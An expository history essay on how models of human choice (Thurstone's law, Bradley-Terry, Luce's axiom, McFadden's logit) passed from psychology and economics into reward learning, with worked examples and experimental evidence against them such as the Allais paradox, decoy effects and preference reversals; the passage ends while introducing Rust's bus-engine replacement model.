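# How models of human choice moved from economics into reward learning

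## Utility and choice models, 1927 to 1974

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what people want from what they do or say they prefer, and then train a robot or a language model to pursue it. In a common version, a person called a rater sees two outputs of a system, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A statistical model uses many thousands of these picks to give each output a score, called the reward. Further training then adjusts the system to maximise this reward.

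Inferring scores from raters' picks requires a theory of how the gap between two scores translates into the probability of picking one output over the other. Nobody can read the scores directly from the picks, because raters disagree with one another and one rater may judge the same pair differently a week later. Most reward learning uses a rule that psychologists, statisticians and economists developed between 1927 and 1974. They also argued about what the numbers measure, whether real choices follow the rule, and whether choices are a good guide to what people value. A new field can adopt a formula without taking up such arguments, and this history is about how far that happened in reward learning.

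The rule combines two lines of work. Economists contributed utility, a number assigned to each option that is higher for preferred options. Psychologists and statisticians contributed an account of choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

### Utility from purchases and gambles

By the mid-1930s most theorists of consumer demand had stopped treating utility as an amount of satisfaction. Lenfant (2018) recounts in *Probabilising the consumer* that after a 1934 paper by John Hicks and Roy Allen, the theory required only a ranking of the options. If a shopper prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences just as well as 900, 2 and 1.

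Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to start from purchases, a method that economists call revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost no more. The purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. Consistency then forbids the shopper to buy the second basket on another day, at other prices, when the first is still affordable. A stronger condition forbids longer cycles, in which the shopper reveals a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. By 1950, in Lenfant's account, Samuelson had shown that for a shopper who obeys the stronger condition, theorists could work equally well with revealed preferences or with an ordinal utility function. (Whether a purchase shows what a person values is a later dispute.)

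John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, got a more informative kind of number by considering gambles. Their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944, and the second edition of 1947 added the proof. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the modern statement, the theorem needs four axioms about a person's preferences over lotteries:

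- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, also ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if L is better than M, then a chance p of L and otherwise N is better than the same chance p of M and otherwise N, whatever N is.

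A person satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The person's preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit. Suppose the best outcome A has utility 1, the worst outcome C has utility 0, and the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Then B must have utility 0.6, whereas ordinal utility would allow any number between 0 and 1.

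This result depends heavily on the independence axiom, which, according to Lenfant, economists argued over a good deal around 1950. Yet both theories describe a person whose preferences are fixed and whose choices follow from them. If someone takes tea on some mornings and coffee on others, with nothing else different, the theories can explain it only as indifference between the two.

Daniel McFadden recalls in *Decisiones económicas* (2001), the Spanish text of his December 2000 Nobel lecture, that before the 1960s economists fitted demand equations for a representative consumer and added an error term for whatever was left over. The theory constrained average behaviour but did not constrain the spread around it. In 1936, the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had instead let p(x, y) stand for the probability that a consumer, presented with the same choice several times, ranks x above y.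 He took the idea from American psychologists who had studied the smallest differences people can perceive. Lenfant finds that other economists almost never mentioned this work before 1950.

### Choices that vary

For psychologists variable answers were ordinary data. A person who lifts two nearly equal weights will sometimes call the lighter one heavier, and does so more often as the difference shrinks. L. L. Thurstone turned this regularity into a measuring instrument in 1927 with what he called the law of comparative judgment. Each stimulus has a true level v. On each occasion the person perceives that level plus a normally distributed error, and reports whichever stimulus seems greater. The probability of ranking A above B is then

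P(A over B) = Φ((v(A) − v(B))/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. Equal levels give a probability of one half. A gap of one s gives 84%. An experimenter can run the calculation backwards and recover distances on the scale from how often people confuse the stimuli, and nothing in the mathematics requires the stimuli to be weights. If v stands for satisfaction, the law describes a choice.

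Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians, published a simpler formula for paired comparisons in 1952. Each item has a positive strength w, and

P(A over B) = w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The standard example is sports players who meet in pairs, but the model applies to anything that wins and loses. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) uses it to rank machine-learning algorithms by their results on many data sets. Multiplying every strength by the same constant changes no prediction. The model is easier to understand in terms of the logarithm of strength, u = log w, because the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is u(A) − u(B).

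R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, reached the same result in 1959 from an axiom about choice among any number of options. Under this axiom, now called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds of choosing one option over another do not change when other options are added or removed. If a diner choosing between fish and chicken picks fish twice as often, the ratio must stay at two to one when both are on a menu of ten dishes.

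The axiom fixes the form of the whole model in a few steps. Take the full set of options and let w(i) be the probability of choosing option i from it, with every such probability above zero. In any smaller set S, the axiom requires the choice probabilities to stand in the same ratios as the w's. They must also add up to one. Hence

P(A from S) = w(A) / (sum of w(k) over every option k in S)

and with two options in S this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The axiom had a practical appeal for experimenters, as McFadden points out in the lecture, since they could run experiments on pairs and deduce the choices people would make from larger sets. It is also a strong restriction, and Gerard Debreu objected as early as 1960 that it gives wrong answers when two of the options are near copies of each other.

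### Joining the two lines

The economist Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's and Luce's results into economics in 1960 in two papers, one of them written with H. D. Block. Marschak interpreted Thurstone's perceived stimulus as a utility. The person still picks the option with the highest utility, as in economic theory, but part of that utility varies at random. Economists call this a random-utility model.

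Block and Marschak proved that some random-utility model lies behind every set of choice probabilities of Luce's form. Their proof did not show what the random part looks like. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field, credits the psychologist Anthony Marley with a simpler proof that did. McFadden then established the converse: if the random parts are independent and share one distribution, Luce's formula follows only when that distribution is the Gumbel, also called the type I extreme-value distribution. (The 1976 survey calls it Weibull, a name that statisticians now keep for a different curve.)

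The derivation is short. Let the utility of option i be u(i) + e(i), where u(i) is fixed and e(i) is noise. Each noise term is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose the noise on option A happens to equal x. Then A wins if every other option j has noise below x + u(A) − u(j). Because the draws are independent, the probability of that event is a product of Gumbel terms, one for each rival, and the product collapses into a single exponential:

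exp(−exp(−x) × R), where R is the sum of exp(u(j) − u(A)) over the rivals of A.

The value x is itself random, with density exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over all x gives the probability that A wins. The substitution t = exp(−x) reduces the integral to that of exp(−t(1 + R)) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + R). Multiplying top and bottom by exp(u(A)) yields

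P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (sum of exp(u(k)) over all options k, including A).

This is the logit choice rule. Machine-learning researchers know it as the softmax or Boltzmann rule. For a pair it becomes

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Once the utilities are set, the rule fixes every choice probability. Suppose answers A, B and C to the same question have utilities 2, 1 and 0. Raters who see only A and B pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), about 73%. B also beats C 73% of the time because the gap in utility is again 1, and A beats C 88% of the time because the gap is 2. The exponentials of the utilities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so raters who see all three answers pick them with probabilities 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The odds of A against B are 2.72 to 1 with or without C, as IIA requires.

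A researcher works in the other direction, from observed choices to utilities. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the estimated utility gap is log(73/27), or 0.99. With similar data on B and C, the researcher can forecast how often A will beat C before anyone has compared them. The model predicts that A will beat C more often than B does, a mild form of consistency that the economist Andreas Papandreou and colleagues looked for experimentally in the 1950s. Lenfant reports that more than 80% of answers agreed with it, though the design allowed no statistical test. The exact figure of 88% for A against C is a far more demanding prediction than the ordering.

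Choice data do not determine the zero point or the unit of the utilities. Adding 5 to all three utilities changes no probability, because the rule depends only on the differences between them. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Nobel Prize's background paper to the award the two economists shared, gives the rule with a multiplier on utility that is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same factor therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged. As the multiplier grows without limit, the model approaches the older deterministic one, in which the consumer always chooses the best option.

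The two lines of work measure utility differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from the gambles a person will accept, while logit utilities come from how often people choose one sure thing over another. The logit derivation does not guarantee that the two scales agree, or that maximising average logit utility over uncertain outcomes respects anybody's preferences about risk. Marschak and McFadden joined utility maximisation to variable choice, but they did not derive the expected-utility theorem from choice frequencies.

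### What the noise stands for

McFadden came to the rule through a student's thesis. In 1965 Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, had data on how the California highway department chose freeway routes and asked McFadden for help analysing them. He knew the psychologists' work and wrote an econometric version of Luce's model, in which the utility of a route was a weighted sum of measured attributes such as construction cost, length, and the parkland and open space it would take. The weights represented the department's tastes. Estimating them meant finding the values that made the observed choices most probable, which required a computer program that was not ready until after Cottingham had finished the thesis. The full theory followed in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that became a book chapter in 1974.

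Economists already had logit formulas for several options, but McFadden gave the noise in them a new interpretation. According to the Nobel Prize paper, Thurstone and Luce regarded individual choice as inherently probabilistic. McFadden instead treated each person as a deterministic maximiser with definite tastes, and attributed the randomness to differences between people that the analyst's data do not record. The 1976 survey explains that both interpretations produce the same probabilities. It does not matter whether one person draws a fresh utility function for every choice or the experimenter samples at random from a population of people with fixed but different utility functions.

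The equivalence made the psychologists' model acceptable to economists, but it hides whether choices vary within each person or between people. Suppose 100 raters each compare A with B once and 73 pick A. Every rater might lean mildly towards A and waver if asked again, or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. One answer per rater is not enough to distinguish these cases, and the logit rule assigns the same utility gap of 0.99 in both. That number describes a typical rater in the first case, but in the second it describes the composition of the group and may not fit any individual's preferences.

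The logit rule spread faster than its rivals partly because it was easier to compute, which is not evidence that people choose this way. A model with normally distributed noise, closer to Thurstone's, can avoid IIA by letting the noise on similar options be correlated, but McFadden's 1976 survey describes the calculation for that model as demanding with four or five options and impractical with more. The logit formula needs only exponentials and a sum. When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the function the computer maximises also has a single peak, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower one.

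### The BART forecast

Some evidence came from the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway that San Francisco was building in the early 1970s. Planners needed to predict who would ride it. Their standard tool was the gravity model, which divides a city into zones and makes the flow of trips between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. McFadden, writing in Access Magazine, a University of California transport publication, objected that such a model ignores the link between people's circumstances and their choices, and can hardly handle a means of transport that does not yet exist. A logit model can handle a new option because it describes each option by attributes such as cost and waiting time. It estimates the weights of these attributes from choices among existing options, then adds the new option to the sum used to calculate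 choice probabilities.

McFadden's group surveyed Bay Area travellers before the service began, fitted the model and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The Nobel lecture gives the results for the journeys to work of 631 people:

| Way of travelling to work | Forecast share (standard error) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% (11.4) | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% (10.7) | 21.7% |
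| Bus | 14.9% (3.7) | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% (2.5) | 6.2% |

The official forecast of 1973 had put BART's share of work trips at about 15%. Total ridership also fell short of BART's own initial forecast for 1975, with 131,400 riders instead of the predicted 258,500, according to Access Magazine (2016).

The forecast of 6.3% was closer to the actual 6.2% than the method could reliably achieve. With a standard error of 2.5 points, an outcome of 2% or 10% would also have been compatible with the forecast, and McFadden says in the lecture that the group was lucky. But the official forecast of 15% was more than three standard errors away, so luck does not explain why the model did better. The model was less successful at identifying individual riders. It had assigned the 39 people in the sample who ended up riding BART an average probability of 29% of doing so, against about 5% for everyone else.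 It separated likely riders from unlikely ones, and its total was right partly because its errors cancelled. McFadden has also conceded that the group was right partly for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus once BART was running. He also says in the lecture that the group's treatment of substitution between ways of travelling was much inferior to later methods.

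### Three routes into a new field

Within a few decades of the BART study, the logit rule was standard in transport planning, marketing, political science and applied economics. It reached these fields by different routes. According to the 1976 survey, economists' practice had been to "rediscover or translate models and methods from psychology and statistics", which are two distinct processes.

McFadden translated Luce's and Marschak's work directly, by reading it, building on it and citing it. Readers of the 1976 survey can follow its references back to the axiom and to Debreu's objection, which the survey repeats, though they may still disregard the objection.

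An idea can also pass between two fields through a third, and it then arrives in the third field's version. Transport planners in London, Paris and Hong Kong adopted discrete-choice models developed by economists, who had taken the core of those models from psychology. A planner who learned the models from econometrics would have understood the noise as unrecorded differences between travellers, and might never have heard that Thurstone had treated it as variation within one person's judgment.

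Researchers have also found the same formulas independently, and people who find a formula for themselves start without the arguments that earlier users had about it. McFadden counts at least three separate streams of work that led to the logit model for several options, one from biological testing, one from studies of travel decisions, and his own from the theory of choice. He had a working computer program in 1965 and learned of John Cragg and Henri Theil's parallel work only during a visit to Chicago in 1966–67. The pairwise formula has appeared in still more places. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) cites work on psychological scaling, sports tournaments and the axioms behind PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages.

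Reference lists can establish the first route, and often the second if the citations are followed back far enough. The third is harder to prove because the citation is missing both when an idea was rediscovered and when it was borrowed without acknowledgment.

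## Evidence against the models, 1951 to 2000

Economists and psychologists raised several objections to these models from the 1950s onwards, including Debreu's complaint about near copies. Some can be met by changing the formula, but others cast doubt on the assumption that each option has a utility for the researcher to find.

### Allais's gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample to expected utility in 1952, the year of a conference on risk in Paris, and published it in 1953. It consists of two choices, which Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, a history of the argument, states in millions of francs:

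| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 500 with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

Allais held that a very prudent person would take the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. Nobody who maximises expected utility can do both. The first decision implies

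u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from each side leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). The second decision reduces to the same inequality with the sign reversed.

The choices Allais predicted conflict with the independence axiom. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed this in 1954 by restating the gambles as a raffle with 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes, 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second. The gambles differ only on tickets 1 to 11. In both choices, the safer gamble pays 100 on all eleven, while the riskier one pays 500 on ten and nothing on the other. Savage admitted that he had first chosen as Allais predicted, but on seeing the raffle he treated that as a mistake and changed one answer, whereas Allais did not think it was a mistake. Mongin shows that Allais was arguing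 about what a rational person may do, and that the debate in Paris was mainly about the same question. Most theorists treated the example as a curiosity until the late 1970s, when they began to use it as evidence about how people behave.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky report a version with smaller sums, in which 72 people answered questions about imaginary amounts of Israeli money. Offered either 2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the certain sum. Offered either a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% took the chance of 2,500.

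The random variation in a logit model cannot account for these answers. The safer gamble's advantage in expected utility is 0.34 u(2,400) − 0.33 u(2,500) − 0.01 u(0) in both choices. A logit rule applied to expected utility therefore predicts that the same share of people will choose the safer gamble each time, but the actual shares were 82% and 17%.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a replacement, prospect theory, with two changes. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also multiply these values by decision weights, which differ from the stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave both parts a definite form. The value of a change x in money is

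v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

and the weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

They estimated the parameters from the answers of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ, the weighting parameter for gains. The same weighting formula has a separate parameter for losses, estimated at 0.69. Large replications came only decades later.

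The exponent α sets how quickly the value of extra gains diminishes. At 0.88, a gain of 200 is worth 1.84 times a gain of 100, so people tend to prefer a sure 100 to an even chance of 200. The exponent β, also 0.88, does the same for losses. Losing 200 is 1.84 times as bad as losing 100, so people tend to prefer an even chance of losing 200 to a sure loss of 100. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, with a loss of 100 counting 2.25 times as much as a gain of 100.

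The parameter γ controls how much probabilities are distorted, with no distortion at γ = 1. When γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance gets 0.42, and a 99% chance gets 0.91. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that the heavy weight on small probabilities could help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

For gambles with several possible gains, the 1992 version applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, which accounts for the answers of the 72 respondents. In the first choice, moving from a certain 2,400 to a 99% chance of at least 2,400 lowers the weight by 0.09, and a 33% chance of an extra 100 is not enough to make up for that. In the second choice, the 33% and 34% chances have weights of 0.334 and 0.339, which are so close that the gamble with the larger prize is preferred.

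Prospect theory drops the independence axiom and the assumption that people judge outcomes by final wealth, but it keeps most of expected utility theory. Once the reference point is fixed, the 1992 formulas still assign one number to each gamble, and the person still chooses the gamble with the highest number. An economist could put that number into the logit rule in place of expected utility and estimate the parameters from choices in the usual way.

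### The red bus and the blue bus

Debreu's objection concerned the other half of the theory, the rule that turns utilities into probabilities. His 1960 version used gramophone records. A listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five, does the same when the symphony has a different conductor, and has no preference between the two conductors. When all three records are available, Luce's axiom keeps the odds of Debussy against either Beethoven recording at 3 to 2. Debussy's probability therefore falls from 3/5 to 3/7, so just adding a second recording of the same symphony makes Beethoven the more likely choice.

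Transport economists usually illustrate the problem with buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The company then paints some of its buses blue without changing fares, routes or waiting times. A sensible forecast leaves the car's share at 1/2 and gives each colour of bus 1/4. But the logit rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus equal, and the blue bus is exactly as good as the red one, so all three get 1/3. The rule therefore predicts that a sixth of all commuters will switch from car to bus because some buses were repainted.

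The error comes from assuming that noise is independent across options. Anything that puts a commuter off the red bus, such as rain at the stop, puts them off the blue bus equally. Econometricians developed three main ways to allow for this correlation.

The nested logit model places similar options in a group, or nest, and lets the noise within the nest be correlated. For a car and a nest of buses,

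P(car) = exp(u(car)) / (exp(u(car)) + S), where S = (sum of exp(u(k)/m) over the buses)^m.

The parameter m lies between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the formula is the ordinary logit rule, and as m approaches 0, identical buses count as a single option. With all utilities at zero and m = 0.5, the car is chosen 41% of the time and each bus 29%. McFadden showed in the late 1970s that the formula still follows from utility maximisation. However, the analyst has to decide which options belong together, and IIA still holds within each nest.

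Probit models use Thurstone's normal noise. If the noise on the two buses has a correlation of 0.9, the car keeps 45% of the choices. These models had been too slow to compute for more than a few options. Computation became much less of an obstacle once econometricians learned to simulate the probabilities by drawing random utilities many times and counting how often each option had the highest utility.

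Mixed logit represents the similarity between options through differences in people's tastes. Each person follows the ordinary logit rule, but the weights on the attributes vary across the population, and the analyst averages the resulting probabilities. Suppose half the commuters put the utility of any bus 3 units above the car's and the other half put it 3 units below. Adding a second bus then lowers the car's share from 50% to 47%. Each commuter's choice probabilities satisfy IIA, but the group's shares do not, because the red bus and the blue bus appeal to the same people.

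Jerry Hausman, an econometrician, and McFadden published a test of IIA in 1984. The analyst first estimates the weights on cost, time and other attributes from everybody's choices among all the options. The second step deletes one option, drops the people who chose it, and estimates the weights again. Under IIA the two sets should differ only through sampling error. If a and b are the lists of weights from the full and the reduced data, and V(a) and V(b) are their estimated covariance matrices, the test statistic is

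(b − a)′ (V(b) − V(a))⁻¹ (b − a)

which in large samples follows a chi-squared distribution when IIA is true. A large value counts against the ordinary logit model. The test needs menus of at least three options, since deleting one of two leaves nothing to choose between.

All these repairs drop Luce's axiom as a general law of choice and allow that a single set of weights may not describe any actual person. They keep the assumption that a person has a utility for each option at the moment of choosing and takes the option with the highest. In 2000 McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit model, with suitable variables and a suitable distribution of tastes, can approximate any random-utility model as closely as desired. Any failure that no mixed logit model can fix would therefore be a failure of random utility itself.

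### Decoys

Marketing researchers had already found such a failure. In any random-utility model, adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability of choosing an existing one, because whenever A has the highest utility of three options, it also has the highest utility of any two that include it. Psychologists call this property regularity, and in 1977 Luce could still describe it as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

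Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) refuted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* with a questionnaire given to 153 business students. The students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality score of 50, and another cost $2.60 and scored 70, so neither was better on both attributes. The researchers then added a decoy, such as a beer that cost $1.80 and scored 40. This decoy was worse than the first beer, the target, but still cheaper than the second.

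Only 2% of choices went to a decoy, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. These figures compare different groups of students. When 93 students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share differed by only 3 points between the two sessions, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

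The decoy's position mattered. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weaker attribute added 13 points, perhaps because a 20-point advantage in quality looks smaller when the scores shown range from 40 to 70 rather than from 50 to 70. This cannot be the whole explanation, since extending the range to 30 added nothing more. The choices were hypothetical, and the products were described only by pairs of numbers. The researchers called for trials in shops and mail-order catalogues.

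The decoy effect is the opposite of the bus example. A second bus takes riders mostly from the bus it duplicates, whereas a slightly inferior beer leads more drinkers to choose the beer it most resembles. Correlated noise can produce the bus pattern but not the decoy effect. An analyst can still fit the data with a logit model by letting one option's utility depend on the attributes of another. Each utility is then specific to a menu, so a ranking estimated from one menu may not hold on another.

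### Choices that go in circles

A decoy can affect choices only when the menu has at least three options. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for evidence against the models in choices between two options. If each option has one number, and the option with the higher number is chosen more than half the time, then whenever A is usually chosen over B and B over C, A must usually be chosen over C. This property, called weak stochastic transitivity, holds for both Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model.

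Tversky designed five gambles to break it:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The discs of neighbouring gambles look nearly alike, which tempts people to choose the larger prize, but the difference in chances between a and e is obvious. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 who tended towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions they compared every pair 20 times, knowing that they would play one of their chosen gambles for money at the end of each session.

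Six of the eight students had circular preferences, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. The first student preferred a to b in 75% of comparisons, b to c in 85%, c to d in 80% and d to e in 85%. Under the logit rule, the utility gaps implied by these figures add up to a 99.7% chance of preferring a to e, but the student preferred a to e in 15% of comparisons.

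Because Tversky preselected the participants, the experiment does not show how common such cycles are, and he did not present it as a survey. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered the data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and found that there was still no unambiguous evidence even that some people reliably cycle. Tversky did obtain a similar result in a second experiment, in which 15 students selected from 36 chose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skill. About 31% of all triples of applicants formed a cycle, while a transitive model with random error predicted 20%.

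A theorem in the same paper explains why cycles might arise without carelessness. Suppose a person compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With three or more attributes, this method is guaranteed to be transitive only if every conversion is proportional, so that half the difference counts half as much. Anyone who disregards small differences violates this condition. Tversky's example is a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089, accepts one modest extra after another until the price reaches $2,593, and then realises that the basic car was the better buy.

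The well-known argument for transitivity is that a person who prefers y to x, z to y and x to z should be willing to pay a little for each exchange, and so can end up with the original option and less money. Tversky accepted this argument but doubted that the students were irrational, because comparing attributes one at a time saves effort and usually gives a good answer. He designed the experiment to exploit the cases where it does not. When preferences form a cycle, though, the winner of a series of paired comparisons depends on their order, and no scale of utilities can reproduce all the results.

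### Choosing and pricing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two psychologists in Oregon, asked people about the same gambles in two ways. In Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, one bet in each pair offered a high probability of a modest win (the P bet) and the other a lower probability of a large win (the $ bet). A typical P bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $ bet paired with it gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

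In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If a price measures what a bet is worth to its owner, the preferred bet should have the higher price. But 127 of the students gave the $ bet a higher price every time they had chosen the P bet. Students rarely chose the $ bet and then gave the P bet a higher price.

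Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether one stable ranking plus random errors could produce these results, even with a different error rate in each task. No combination of error rates fitted the results. High motivation did not remove the effect either. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money after lengthy instructions, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they made final decisions. Six reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and another five did so sometimes.

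The researchers interviewed these eleven and tried to persuade them to change their answers. In one transcript, from Lichtenstein and Slovic, the student had chosen the P bet over the $ bet three times but settled on prices of 550 points for the $ bet and 400 for the P bet. An experimenter could sell this student the $ bet for 550, exchange it for the preferred P bet, and buy that back for 400, making 150 points per round. Of the eleven, six changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this money pump. The other two refused to change any and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

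Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to people pricing a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. This inflates the price of the $ bet. A choice between two bets provides no such starting point. The second experiment, in which students named buying prices, supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, the students' bids were related to the relative size of the two prizes but not to the difference in possible losses. The reverse was true of their choices.

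Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino and reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that the patrons behaved like the students. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. Their 1979 paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, lists possible flaws in the earlier work, including weak incentives, confusion, and people's suspicion of experiments run by psychologists. Grether and Plott designed their own experiments to rule these out, but the reversals persisted. After choosing the P bet, people priced the $ bet higher in 56% of cases when no money depended on their answers and in 70% of cases when money did. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether managed to lower the rate of reversals in 1996.

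Prospect theory with a fixed reference point does not explain preference reversals, because it gives each bet a single value, which should determine both which bet a person chooses and how they price each one. Mixed logit does not explain them either, because differences between people cannot explain why one person ranks the same two bets in opposite orders an hour apart, or why the reversals nearly always go in the same direction.

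### Constructed preferences

Slovic and other psychologists concluded that people often don't have a preference until they are asked for one. They form it while answering, based on whatever the task makes prominent, so a different task leads them to a different answer. A student in the third experiment described this process, saying that when the $ bet appeared alone, its worth "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". Lichtenstein and Slovic later reprinted Grether and Plott's paper in a book they edited, *The Construction of Preference*.

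The claim that people construct preferences does not imply that preferences are arbitrary. Nobody needs to construct a preference for $4 over $1, and Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals before running the first experiment. Construction matters most where the options are unfamiliar or force people to trade one attribute against another, which are also the cases where researchers have most reason to ask people what they prefer.

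This conclusion gives up much more of the models than the econometric repairs do. The repairs treat departures from the logit rule as information about correlated noise or varied tastes, so a better model with more data can still recover the underlying utilities. But if people construct their preferences, more data from the same task will give a more precise measure of the preferences that task produced, not of any underlying utility. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore advised being suspicious of any utility function inferred from bids or choices.

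Econometricians had a practical reason to keep using the models despite this evidence. Even if a commuter constructs a preference only at the bus stop, a model fitted to such decisions can forecast the next one if circumstances stay much the same. The forecast can be accurate even if the estimated utilities don't exist in anybody's head. But using those utilities to judge which option is better for the commuter, or to predict answers to a different kind of question, requires stable preferences, and the reversal experiments give reason to doubt that people always have them.

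## Inferring rewards from behaviour, 1987 to 2010

Many decisions have later consequences, unlike those of the commuters in McFadden's survey, who could take the bus on Monday without changing their options on Tuesday. Someone who puts off a repair saves money now but risks a breakdown later, so the choice depends on the person's expectations as well as their preferences. In the 1980s economists extended the logit rule to sequences of such decisions, a method called dynamic discrete choice. Machine-learning researchers took up the same problem in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and by 2010 they had arrived at the same formula.

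### Harold Zurcher's engines

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided whether to continue ordinary maintenance on each bus or replace its engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) set out to infer from these decisions what Zurcher took the costs to be. A new engine for one of the more recent models cost about $9,500. The cost of keeping an old one is harder to observe, because it includes the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down.

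Zurcher supplied about ten years of records on 162 buses, and Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest. Across the whole fleet, engines lasted five years and a little over 200,000 miles on average, but Zurcher replaced some before 90,000 miles and others after 380,000. Rust pointed out that operations researchers had long known how to derive the best replacement policy from costs. He called inferring costs from decisions the "inverse" problem.

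In a footnote, Rust responded to the kind of laboratory evidence that Allais's successors had collected. He argued that participants in experiments on risky choice lack incentives and time to learn, whereas Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and an incentive to keep his job. Grether and Plott had already found that paying participants did not eliminate preference reversals, though their participants lacked Zurcher's long experience.

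In the notation of the economist Iskhakov, Zurcher's monthly payoff from an engine with mileage x is −c(x) if he keeps it and −RC − c(0) if he replaces it, where c is the monthly running cost, including lost goodwill, and RC is the price of replacement. A manager who cared only about these payoffs would replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher did not, so Rust followed McFadden and assumed that Zurcher saw things missing from the records, such as the sound of an engine. The model represents them by adding a random shock to each action's payoff, which Zurcher observes but the analyst does not.

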